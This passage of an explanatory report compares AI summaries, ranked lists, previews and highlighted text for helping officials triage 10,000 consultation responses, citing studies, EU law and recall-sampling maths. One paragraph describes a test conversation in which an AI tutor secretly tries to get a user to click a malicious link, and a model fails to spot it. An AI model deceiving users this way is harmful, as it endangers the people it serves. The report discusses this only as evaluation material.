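Across the experiments, people who read summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person. In the fourth experiment, other participants rated the advice from the third. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who didn't know how the writers had done their research found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy,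 and were less willing to follow it.

Participants in Melumad and Yun's research reported shallower knowledge even when links appeared next to the summary. Melumad (2025) explains in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that once people had the summary, they had little motivation to dig into the sources.

These experiments come closest to a direct comparison between giving people a substitute and sending them to the sources. The one with identical facts is the most useful because it shows that the form of the output matters even when the content doesn't change. But the researchers measured what people felt they had learned and how good their advice was, not whether either group had come to believe something false. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether summaries mislead people.

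People with summaries also spent less time studying, which may explain some of the difference. Someone who used the saved time to read further might not end up behind. Participants received the same payment however good their advice was, so they had less reason to open the sources than an official who has to defend a heating policy. The early experiments also used imaginary situations, although later ones with more personally relevant topics gave similar results.

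### A summary placed above the links

Melumad and Yun assigned their participants a task, whereas Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment on people's own searches. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks. Google worked as usual for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.

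Google produced an overview, or would have, for about 42% of searches. On those searches, hiding the overview raised the average number of clicks to outside websites from 0.38 to 0.61 and cut the share of searches with no such click from 72% to 54%. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

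Overviews contain many links to their sources. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the results page, so the lower figure includes clicks from the overview itself. A summary placed above the links therefore replaces much of the reading even when the sources are one click away.

The people who lost the overviews didn't seem to miss them. Over 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure, and the groups gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. But Agarwal and Sen didn't measure whether participants' answers were correct. Clicking less does no harm to someone who wanted the boiling point of ethanol and got it, but it can leave someone else without a condition she needed from a page she didn't open.

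The summary's position may matter a great deal. In searches where the overview belonged at the top of the page, people made 0.32 clicks per search with it and 0.60 without it. Where it belonged lower down, they made 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. This suggests that the consultation dashboard should show the responses first and the summary below them. But Google decides where to put each overview, and it may put them lower for questions that people would have researched anyway. Measuring how much of the difference comes from position would require an experiment that moves the same summary up and down the page.

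The remaining 295 participants saw AI Mode, Google's chat interface, whenever they searched. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches by people using ordinary Google. Many participants in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory. The whole paper is still marked preliminary.

### Flags, conclusions and the cost of checking

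The effort of checking matters most when people read to judge a case, and the best evidence on this comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of doctors working with AI and found a contrast between two kinds of task. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 5.0 without it. In a trial of 685 patients, software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy helped doctors find adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

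The result was different when doctors had to make sense of a whole case. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and half the physicians could also use GPT-4. Blinded experts scored their reasoning, and the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

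The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that did much better than they did. According to Sánchez, this was because they couldn't easily tell when to believe it. A mark on an image directs attention to one spot, and a doctor can check it by looking there. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently.

Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, and no trial has tested it. The screening trials and the GPT-4 trial differed in task, software and doctors' training as well as the form of the output. Physicians also had to write their own prompts for GPT-4, and Goh and colleagues suggest that some wrote them badly. Other physicians may have stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one wouldn't necessarily be easier to check.

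Another experiment in the review suggests the hypothesis is too simple. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category that they believed came from an AI, and the suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 images. On those images, even the very experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This fits the idea that conclusions are riskier than marks. But the radiologists had the image in front of them, so having the source at hand was not enough to make the suggestion easy to check.

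A proper test of the hypothesis would have to use the same model and cases throughout, showing some doctors the model's diagnosis and others only the findings it flagged as important. If Sánchez is right, the second group should gain more from the model, or at least lose less when it is wrong.

#### When candidate answers help

The closest thing to such a test is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which used ordinary people and a wider range of questions. It compared two kinds of help on questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The other group saw the question broken into subtasks and worked on those the model was least sure of, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

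The comparison covered 122 questions, and GPT-5-mini's own answer was right on 46 of them.

| Help given | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

When the model was right, people did much better with candidate answers than with subtasks. When it was wrong, neither kind of help was significantly better than the other or than no help. People adopted one of the model's suggestions 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell when it was wrong.

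The conclusions helped more than the alternative, which seems to count against Sánchez, but the experiment can't show whether they work better than flags or marks on the source, because neither group saw any. When Xu and colleagues examined individual questions, they also found that the effort of verification mattered. Candidate answers helped when they made the right answer easier to confirm, for instance by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. People were then using the answer as a pointer to a passage. On tedious questions that a careful person could have solved alone, a wrong suggestion tempted people to skip the work.

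The effort needed to check an output may therefore matter more than whether it is a flag or a sentence. A diagnosis that cites the two test results it depends on could be easier to check than a vague warning that something in a 90-page file looks unusual.

Some subtasks directed attention to the wrong part of the problem, which is a risk for any tool that guides reading. The test included questions about whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link, but GPT-5-mini split the problem into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about the tutor's behaviour. The final answer was wrong on every deception question. The consultation team would have the same problem if it asked for safety reports and the tool highlighted passages about heating bills, because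 officials could easily check each highlight and still be reading the wrong passages.

### When preparing a decision becomes making it

European law also distinguishes between helping someone decide and deciding for them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, including filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight. Under a July 2026 amendment, these requirements will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027.

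Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for a person's assessment, improves work a person has already finished, or detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment. The Act's recitals give examples such as sorting incoming documents into categories, spotting duplicate applications, and indexing or searching files.

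Despite the exemption, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or reliability. An employer's tool that separates CVs from cover letters could therefore be exempt, while one that ranks applicants by likely performance could not. Both tools are triage in the broad sense used here, since a recruiter still reads the applications. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons. Under Article 6(5), the European Commission had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples.

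The exemption depends mainly on what a system is intended to do, but people may rely on the system more heavily than its designers intended. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely they were to repay. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency explained its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied information.

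The court disagreed, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU court was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency could refuse to explain a decision it said it hadn't made.

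The ruling covers decisions about individuals, so it wouldn't apply to a consultation summary. Its reasoning is still useful to designers because it is based on how people use an output rather than what the provider calls it. A team can apply a similar test by recording how often its officials disagree with the tool. If they almost never do, the tool could be very accurate, or they could be approving its output without reading. The team could find out which by planting a few errors. Sánchez also proposes studying disagreement rates as a safety indicator for medical AI, though nobody has yet shown how well they work.

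### When replacing the reading is better

The strongest reason to use a substitute is that nobody would otherwise do the reading. One trial in Sánchez's review tested a system that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a form of eye damage, without a specialist checking the images at the time. Among 900 people, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the condition and 90.7% of those without it. A specialist might do better, but if a clinic doesn't have one, it is fairer to compare the system with no screening that day. Some disabled readers are in a similar position if they can only access a document through a substitute.

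The consultation team has the same reason to use a summary for part of its work. After 100 hours of reading, it will have about 8,000 responses left to read. An AI summary of those could reveal a complaint that none of the first 2,000 mentioned, and the team could then open the responses containing it. The team should tell the minister which parts of the advice are based on responses that officials read and which are based on the summary.

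Substitution also makes sense when little depends on the answer. In the expected-cost comparison, even a fairly high error rate is tolerable when L is small, and a two-minute check may be more trouble than the mistakes it prevents. An official who wants to know roughly what a trade association does before a meeting can just read the AI summary. Even Melumad accepts AI for quick factual questions. But the stakes can rise later, for example if a colleague copies the official's note into formal advice.

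The last reason is that a model may read better than the person would. On a test of multiple-choice questions about long stories, used by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini got 80.6% right, compared with 61.1% for the majority answer of a group of human readers and 51.5% for individual readers. The readers were members of the public, and the interface showed a red border if they spent more than 10 minutes on a question. Officials who know their field would probably do better with enough time, but those with a large pile of responses and three minutes for each are also hurried.

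For questions like these, an unchecked answer from the model would be faster and more accurate than the person's own reading. In the GPT-4 trial, too, the model alone outscored the physicians who used it. Adding a human reader to an accurate model doesn't always improve the result, and can make it worse if the person overrules correct answers.

A model that gets 80% of questions right could still get most of the questions about one group of people wrong, and those errors could lean in one direction, as they did when models summarised claims they disagreed with. People who stop reading may also lose the ability to notice such errors. Before replacing reading on grounds of accuracy, a team should compare the model with its own officials, on its own documents and under its usual time pressure, and check which cases each gets wrong as well as how many.

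## Choosing between ranked lists, previews and marked passages

The consultation team has decided that officials will read the possible safety reports themselves. The tool can lead them to those reports by ranking the responses, showing a line or two from each, or marking sentences in the full text. The choice affects how much of each response an official sees before judging it.

### Ranked lists

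To rank documents, software scores how well each one matches a query and sorts them by score. Older systems compare words. Their usual weighting, tf-idf, counts a word more heavily if it is frequent in the document and rare in the rest of the collection. Newer systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and the document's:

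sim(*q*, *d*) = (**e**_q · **e**_d) / (‖**e**_q‖ ‖**e**_d‖)

A search for "carbon monoxide" can then find a letter that only mentions fumes and headaches, which a word count would miss.

A ranked list shows the official complete responses in a new order, so it can't introduce misquotations. But it doesn't help her once she has opened a response, and reading it still takes three minutes.

A ranked list fails when something important is too far down. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, placed the result people needed at different positions on the first page of search results. When it was low on the page, people spent longer searching and succeeded less often. The consultation queue, with 10,000 responses, is much longer than a single page of results.

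Scores are also relative. Some response will always be at the top, even if nobody has reported a safety problem.

### Previews made from the source's own sentences

A preview lets the official skip a response without opening it. The simplest preview shows the title and the first few sentences. This suits news stories, which put the main point first, but it is useless for a letter that begins "I am writing in response to your consultation".

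A *query-biased summary* shows the sentences that best match what the reader is looking for. Tombros and Sanderson (1998), in *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval*, built a system that made them for Wall Street Journal articles. It gave each sentence points for containing words from the title, for being a heading or one of the first two sentences, and for containing clusters of words that were frequent in the article. It then added a score for the query:

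query score = (number of query words in the sentence)² / (number of words in the query)

Squaring favours sentences that contain several query words. For a five-word query, a sentence with four of the words scores 3.2, and a sentence with two scores 0.8. The system showed the highest-scoring sentences, up to 15% of the article and never more than five.

Tombros and Sanderson tested the summaries on 20 people, mostly postgraduate students. Each person worked on five queries and had five minutes per query to pick out the relevant articles from a ranked list of 50. Half saw query-biased summaries and the other half saw titles and opening sentences. Everyone could open the full articles. The answer key came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), whose assessors had already judged which articles were relevant.

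The query-biased summaries were longer than the openings, which could have explained the results. Tombros and Sanderson therefore reran the second condition with the same number of sentences in both.

| | Query-biased summaries | Title and opening sentences | Openings of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, among articles examined | 65.6% | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Precision | 55.3% | 44.3% | 44.6% |
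| Articles examined per query | 22.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Share of articles opened in full | 1.3% | 23.7% | 15.8% |

The rerun showed no gain in speed, but accuracy still improved, so the improvement came from choosing better sentences rather than from showing more text.

The last row matters most for an AI tool. People with query-biased summaries judged relevance mostly from the summaries and almost stopped opening articles. They made better judgements than people who opened many more articles, but they still missed about a third of the relevant articles they examined. Some of these misses may be disagreements with the assessors, who counted an article as relevant even if only a couple of its sentences were.

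In the same experiment, the part of the list people examined sometimes contained no relevant articles. People who saw openings still marked something as relevant in eight of nine such cases, compared with four of eight for people who saw query-biased summaries.

#### The SUMMAC evaluation

The US government completed a much larger test, called SUMMAC, in May 1998. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports that the test compared 16 summarisation systems, most of which extracted passages from news articles. The participants were 51 professional information analysts. In one task, an analyst saw a topic and either a full article or a summary, and decided whether the article was relevant to the topic. The F-score combines precision and recall into one number.

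| What the analyst read | Seconds per decision | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 58.9 | 0.67 |
| Summary tailored to the topic, no length limit | 33.1 | 0.64 |
| Summary tailored to the topic, at most 10% of the article | 19.8 | 0.53 |
| First 10% of the article | 23.2 | 0.42 |

Summaries without a length limit nearly halved decision time, and the small drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. When summaries were limited to 10% of the article's length, accuracy fell significantly, although tailored summaries still did much better than openings.

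The shortest summaries mostly caused analysts to miss relevant articles. Analysts wrongly rejected a relevant article in 35% of their decisions with the 10% summaries, compared with 26% with full articles. Wrong acceptances hardly changed, at 7% with the summaries and 8% with full articles. Previews that are too short therefore cause the errors that the consultation team is least likely to notice.

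In another task, analysts sorted articles into categories using general summaries, which the systems had written without knowing the categories. Summaries at 10% of the article's length cut the time from 43 to 25 seconds, while longer ones saved no time. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* reports that the short summaries lowered F-score by 14%, a drop that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the short summaries did no harm, because the task was so hard that analysts scored only 0.50 with the full text. Relevance is also partly a matter of opinion, since analysts who judged the same full articles agreed unanimously on fewer than one in five in either task.

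Previews also take time to read. At 20 seconds each, previewing all 10,000 responses would take about 55 of the team's 100 hours and leave time to read only 900 in full. It probably makes more sense to rank the responses first, read the top ones without previews, and use previews further down, where most responses aren't worth opening.

#### Length and clicks

Search engines show a short extract, or snippet, under each result, and researchers have tried to find the best length for it. *Eye tracking in MSN Search* (Cutrell and Guan, 2007) found that longer snippets helped people looking for information but hindered people trying to reach a particular website.

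Studies on phones have had different results. Sachse (2019), in *The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search*, found the opposite pattern, with five-line snippets better than medium ones for reaching a particular site but worse for finding information. Short snippets did badly for both. *What snippet size is needed in mobile web search?* reports that people with long snippets took longer to search and did no better. The officials are looking for information, probably on large screens, so Cutrell and Guan's result is the closest match and favours longer previews. The team should still test a few lengths on its own responses.

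A longer preview also makes it easier to stop without opening the source. When people search and click on nothing, they may have found what they needed in the snippet, which search researchers call *good abandonment*, or they may have given up. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from click records alone. Asking people if they were satisfied isn't enough either, because someone can be satisfied with a wrong answer. In the AI Overviews experiment, satisfaction was nearly the same with and without the overviews.

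### Previews written by a model

Language models can write previews in their own words. *HiPaper* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature review tool covering 131,715 computer science papers. The tool's search results show two short model-written summaries of each paper, one of its background and one of its method, which users can read before deciding whether to look at the full abstract.

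A written preview can be easier to use than a quotation because it can combine points that the source spreads over several sentences. One PhD student who tried HiPaper found its method summaries much easier than full abstracts for quick filtering. But a preview can misstate the source in ways that a quotation can't. Zahraei and colleagues caught models reversing a document's claim in one-sentence summaries, which are about as long as a preview. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often HiPaper's summaries were wrong, or whether the summaries led people to skip papers they needed.

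HiPaper also shows how one tool can move its users from directed reading to replaced reading.

| Function | What it does | Effect on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Rewrites the query and ranks papers by similarity, returning 500 by default | Directs it, but filters out papers below the cut-off |
| Topic clusters | Groups the results into themes and sub-themes | Directs it |
| Background and method summaries | Describe each paper in the list | Direct it if the user opens the paper; replace the abstract if she doesn't |
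| "Similar Paper" and "Dislike" | Show ten related papers; collapse and grey out an unwanted one | Direct it |
| Relation graph | States how the chosen papers are related, for instance that one expands on another, with supporting evidence | Replaces the work of comparing them, unless the user checks |
| Chat | Answers questions about the chosen papers, with citations | Replaces it |

Between searching and chatting, users collect papers in up to three folders called Knowledge Pockets. The chat answers only from papers the user has added to it, so a person decides which papers the model uses. One participant said people should lead the selection of papers.

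The weak point of HiPaper's citations is that they lead only to passages from abstracts, which are all it holds for copyright reasons. A user checking an answer can't follow them to the experiment behind it. One participant said the most frustrating part was being unable to jump directly to the PDF.

Jia and colleagues tested HiPaper on 14 PhD students in computing. Each student worked on one familiar and one unfamiliar topic, with up to 25 minutes per topic to identify three themes and choose two or three representative papers for each. They rated HiPaper's support for search and discovery higher on the unfamiliar topic (5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.83). The study had no comparison system and didn't grade the reviews, so it can't show whether HiPaper helped people find the right papers.

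Some participants used the substitute outputs to find things to read. One described asking the AI to explain an unfamiliar concept, then going back to search for the paper with a better idea of what to look for.

### Marked passages

Marking the text keeps the whole source on the page. Glassman and colleagues favour *grammar-preserving text saliency modulation* because readers can see and judge every choice the AI makes. The software fades less important words to grey, and the words that stay dark still form grammatical sentences. Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024) developed this design to help people skim, in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*.

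It decides what to fade by shortening each paragraph repeatedly:

1. The software sends the paragraph to GPT-4 with an instruction to delete words that add little to the meaning, keep the text readable, and not add or change any words. It requests eight versions.
2. It compares each version with the original, removes any words that GPT-4 added, and restores any that GPT-4 replaced.
3. It scores each version from 0 to 1 on four measures and averages them. The measures are closeness in meaning to the original paragraph, closeness in length to 85% of the previous version, how little GPT-4 had reworded, and how grammatical the result is.
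4. It keeps the best version and repeats the process on that.
5. It stops when none of the eight new versions is shorter.

If every round hit the length target, a 100-word paragraph would shrink to 85 words, then 72, 61 and 52. Each version contains only words from the one before. The reader sees only the original paragraph, with the 15 words cut in the first round in the lightest grey, the 13 cut in the second slightly darker, and so on up to the 52 remaining words, which are black.

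In the sentence "The alarm in the hallway, which the landlord fitted in March, didn't sound when the boiler leaked", the software might fade "which the landlord fitted in March" first and "in the hallway" next. Someone reading only the black words would get "The alarm didn't sound when the boiler leaked", and could still see who fitted the alarm.

Gu and colleagues had the software work on whole paragraphs because it faded little when given one sentence at a time. Given a whole document, it could have faded entire ideas that a reader might care about. They kept the lightest grey dark enough to meet web contrast guidelines, but some readers still found it hard to read.

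#### What the studies found

In a preliminary study, 18 participants read passages of about 450 words from the GRE, a US admissions test for postgraduate study, and answered four questions on each. GPT-4 produced the faded versions of the text, which a person then chose and corrected. Participants finished in 7.9 minutes on average with the faded text, compared with 9.3 minutes with plain text.

One version had a slider that hid the faded words. People using it answered about 0.75 more questions correctly than with plain text, a statistically significant gain. The gain with ordinary faded text was about 0.5 questions and wasn't significant. Gu and colleagues still dropped the slider, partly because the two faded versions didn't differ significantly. It also conflicted with their aim, since readers can't disagree with the removal of words they don't see.

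The main study tested the fully automatic system on another 18 people. They took 8 minutes 7 seconds per passage, about a minute less than with plain text, and scored significantly higher. When asked whether they would like to use each format for their own online reading, they rated the faded text 5.8 out of 7 and plain text 4.7.

The results are promising, but they come from small groups of fluent, mostly young readers working on short exam passages. Gu and colleagues didn't track readers' eye movements or test what happens when the software fades something the reader needs. One participant noticed that the software had faded some transition words, which made the logic harder to follow. This supports the paper's claim that readers can spot a bad choice, but a faded "however" is easier to notice than a faded fact on a subject the reader doesn't know.

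Software using this method could also fade the only words the consultation team needs, because it bases importance on what a paragraph is mainly about. A homeowner, for example, may mention a gas leak in passing in a letter about grants. A tool for finding safety reports should highlight passages that match the team's question, even if they are incidental to the letter.

### When marks do harm

Gu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which fades common words and keeps rare ones dark. It faded about as many words as their own method, but people scored significantly lower with it than with plain text.

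*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) cites 2019 research by Ramírez and colleagues on people sorting texts into categories. Good highlights reduced the time and effort they needed, but poor ones made them less accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues found that highlights can mislead people even when they help on average. They had models answer maths and reading questions and highlight the facts they used, in both the question and the answer. Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers were correct, with up to two minutes per answer. Some saw the highlights and others saw the same answers without them.

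Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 without. When the model was right, highlights raised the share of correct judgements from 78.8% to 84.5%. When the model was wrong, highlights lowered that share from 72.2% to 54.8%, little better than guessing.

Whether highlights improve accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of correct answers, highlights help when

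84.5*p* + 54.8(1 − *p*) > 78.8*p* + 72.2(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 75%. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. On these figures, people with highlights would make about 185 wrong judgements, compared with 218 without them. But they would accept 45 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 28. If accepting a wrong answer is much more costly than rejecting a right one, the highlights do more harm than good even though they reduce the total number of mistakes.

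A likely reason is that the highlights show where a fact came from, but not whether the model used it correctly. The model can quote the right numbers and then subtract them in the wrong order. These highlights came with an answer, so the result may not apply to a consultation tool that marks sentences without giving one.

Some tools combine the two. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2025) describes a system that helps medical researchers decide which papers belong in a review. It splits each paper into overlapping chunks of three to five sentences and compares each chunk with the review's inclusion and exclusion criteria. It highlights the best matches, and a language model then assesses whether each one meets the criterion and gives a reason.

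In a pilot on 16 relevant papers, the system recognised between 75% and 87.5% as meeting each of four criteria, but only eight papers as meeting all four. Small miss rates add up when a document has to pass several tests. If the misses were independent, the four rates would multiply to 47%, close to the 50% observed. The pilot included no irrelevant papers, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

Screening time fell from about 20 minutes a paper to less than one. Nobody reads a full medical paper in a minute, so reviewers must have relied on the highlights and the model's explanations for most of the text.

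### One response in four forms

Suppose a homeowner sends the consultation team this response:

> The heat pump grant is too small for a house like ours. My neighbour says her boiler leaked carbon monoxide and the alarm never sounded. An engineer found no leak, and the alarm worked when he tested it. He then looked at our boiler and said the flue was venting into the loft. Nobody has been back to fix it.

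The safety problem is the flue, which is letting exhaust gases into the homeowner's loft. If the team's query is "boiler carbon monoxide leak alarm", Tombros and Sanderson's formula gives the second sentence a query score of 5, the highest possible. The third sentence scores 0.8, and the two sentences about the flue score 0.

**With ranking only**, the response is at position 1,400 in the queue. An official who gets that far reads all five sentences and finds the mention of the flue. If the team stops at 1,000, nobody reads the response.

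If the flag includes a category, "Carbon monoxide alarm failure", the official opens the response looking for a failed alarm. She learns from the third sentence that the alarm worked, and may close the response as a false positive before she reads about the flue.

With an **extracted sentence**, the official sees "My neighbour says her boiler leaked carbon monoxide and the alarm never sounded." The homeowner did write this, but the extract leaves out the engineer's finding about the flue. The official might wrongly record it as an incident, or dismiss it as hearsay and never learn about the flue.

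**Marked full text** highlights the same misleading sentence, but the correction comes straight after it and the next sentence mentions the flue. She could still skip the unmarked part, but it would be on the page in front of her.

A good language model would probably pick out the flue if the team asked for safety problems in general. The example shows what happens with each form when the tool makes a mistake.

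Extracts are prone to this mistake because a sentence that corrects or limits a claim often doesn't repeat the claim's key words. Gu and colleagues note that choosing which of the author's words to keep can change the meaning, just as paraphrasing can. Pronouns cause a similar problem. In the extract "It failed twice", "it" could be an alarm or a grant application. One system in SUMMAC replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for. That makes an extract clearer, but the words are no longer entirely the author's, and the software may choose the wrong noun.

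### Rules for designing the output

Previews should, where possible, quote the source rather than paraphrase it. Software can check a quotation by searching the response for the exact words, and reject the preview if they aren't there. Checking a paraphrase takes judgement. The tool should also show the sentences before and after the quotation. In the homeowner's response, one extra sentence on each side would have shown that the neighbour's alarm worked, but would not have revealed the problem with the flue.

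A flag should show the official where to look but leave the conclusion to her. "Mentions carbon monoxide" is better than "Carbon monoxide alarm failure" because she still has to find out what happened. This makes the tool a little less convenient, and labels may need to be more specific if different officials handle different kinds of incident, but a more specific label can still name a subject rather than a conclusion.

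Clicking a preview should open the full response at the quoted sentence. Without that link, even an official who doubts a preview may not bother to check it. But a link alone is not enough to make people read, since participants in Tombros and Sanderson's experiment opened few articles.

The tool should also show what it has left out. A preview could be labelled "1 of 5 sentences shown", and a ranked list could show how many responses are below the point where the team stopped, with a way to open them. Similarly, when a user dislikes a paper, HiPaper greys out the entry but leaves it in the list.

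These rules let the team use different forms for different documents. The homeowner's response is only 60 words, so a preview would save almost no time, and the tool should show the full text with highlights. A preview is more useful for a manufacturer's 90-page submission, and each quotation in it should open the page it came from.

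## Setting the threshold and measuring what was missed

Whichever form the output takes, someone has to decide how many responses the tool should flag. Flagging more leaves fewer safety reports unread, but the team runs out of time if there are too many. The team also needs a way to find out how many reports the tool missed, because daily use won't reveal them.

### From a score to a flag

A flagging tool usually gives each response a score, say from 0 to 100, with higher scores for responses that look more like safety reports. It then flags every response that scores at or above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold can only add responses to the flagged set, so recall can't fall. But precision usually falls, because the added responses look less like safety reports.

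So far, the tool has flagged 500 responses, including 150 of the 200 safety reports. Suppose the team lowers the threshold until the tool flags 1,500 responses, including 180 of the safety reports.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses | 500 | 1,500 |
| Safety reports among them | 150 | 180 |
| Recall | 75% | 90% |
| Precision | 30% | 12% |
| Elusion | 50/9,500, or 0.53% | 20/8,500, or 0.24% |
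| Time to read the flagged responses | 25 hours | 75 hours |

At the higher threshold, officials spend 10 minutes reading for each safety report they find. The extra 1,000 responses at the lower threshold take 50 hours to read and contain 30 reports, or 100 minutes per report. Reading everything else to find the last 20 reports would take 425 hours, or more than 21 hours per report.

Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless read. If *c* is the cost of reading a response, *L* is the loss from missing a safety report, and *p* is the chance that the response is one, then the team should read it when

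*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*

If reading a response takes three minutes and a team would spend up to five hours to avoid a miss, it should read any response with more than a 3/300, or 1%, chance of being a safety report. The extra 1,000 responses have an average chance of 3%, so they are worth reading as a group. The remaining 8,500 average 0.24%, so they aren't. If the team would spend only an hour to avoid a miss, the cut-off would be 5%, which is above the extra responses' average, and the team should keep the higher threshold.

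Catching a gas leak that would otherwise be missed could easily be worth more than 21 hours of an official's time. If so, the rule implies reading everything, but the budget allows only 100 hours, so the budget sets the threshold. The calculation is then a good argument for a bigger budget.

The rule needs probabilities, but a tool's scores often aren't probabilities even when they look like them. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested software that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. The consultation team therefore shouldn't copy a threshold from another department. It could read a batch of responses from each part of the score range and count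 the safety reports in each.

### Sampling the unflagged responses

After reading all 1,500 flagged responses, the team knows that it has found 180 safety reports, but not that there are 200 in total. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no analysis of the flagged items alone can put a useful limit on the number of misses. The proof uses a hypothetical second pile with the same flagged responses, in which every unflagged response is a safety report. Someone who reads only flagged responses can't tell the two piles apart, so any limit they state with confidence has to allow for the second one. To get a useful limit, the team has to read some unflagged responses too.

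Lawyers call this an *elusion test*. Suppose the team draws 1,000 of the 8,500 unflagged responses at random, reads them and finds no safety reports. The tool may still have missed some that weren't in the sample. The usual 95% upper bound is the elusion *e* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *e*)^1,000 = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%

That is about 25 of the 8,500 responses, so recall is at least 180/(180 + 25), or about 88%. For any clean sample, 3 divided by the sample size approximates the limit. The formula assumes the same response can be drawn twice. The exact calculation for a finite pile, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give, lowers the limit slightly, to 23 missed reports.

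The team would be lucky to get a clean sample, however. If the tool missed 20 reports, a sample of 1,000 contains 2.4 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is

(7,500/8,500) × (7,499/8,499) × … × (7,481/8,481) ≈ 8%

with one fraction for each missed report. If the team finds two reports in the sample, its best estimate is that the tool missed 17, which would make recall 91%. But the 95% bound rises to about 53 missed reports, so the team can only be confident that recall is at least 77%. The tool is equally good in both cases, and the team was just less lucky with its sample.

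Larger samples tighten the bound and make a misleadingly clean result much less likely.

| Sample size | Reading time | Most reports missed if the sample is clean (95% bound) | Lowest recall | Chance of a clean sample if the tool missed 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 hours | 51 | 78% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 25 | 88% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 100 hours | 13 | 93% | 0.5% |

A team with 100 hours can sample only 500 responses, because reading the flagged ones takes 75 hours. That sample would contain about one safety report on average, and the team would probably find more by reading the next 500 responses in the ranking. The team has to decide how much reading time to use for measuring its recall instead of improving it.

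A cleverer sampling method won't help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of unflagged items a valid test has to examine grows in proportion to the size of the unflagged set divided by the number of misses to rule out. Here that ratio is 8,500/25, or 340, and simple random sampling requires examining about three times that many items. Another method could lower that multiple, but the number of items would still grow in proportion to the ratio.

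#### Two ways to misread the test

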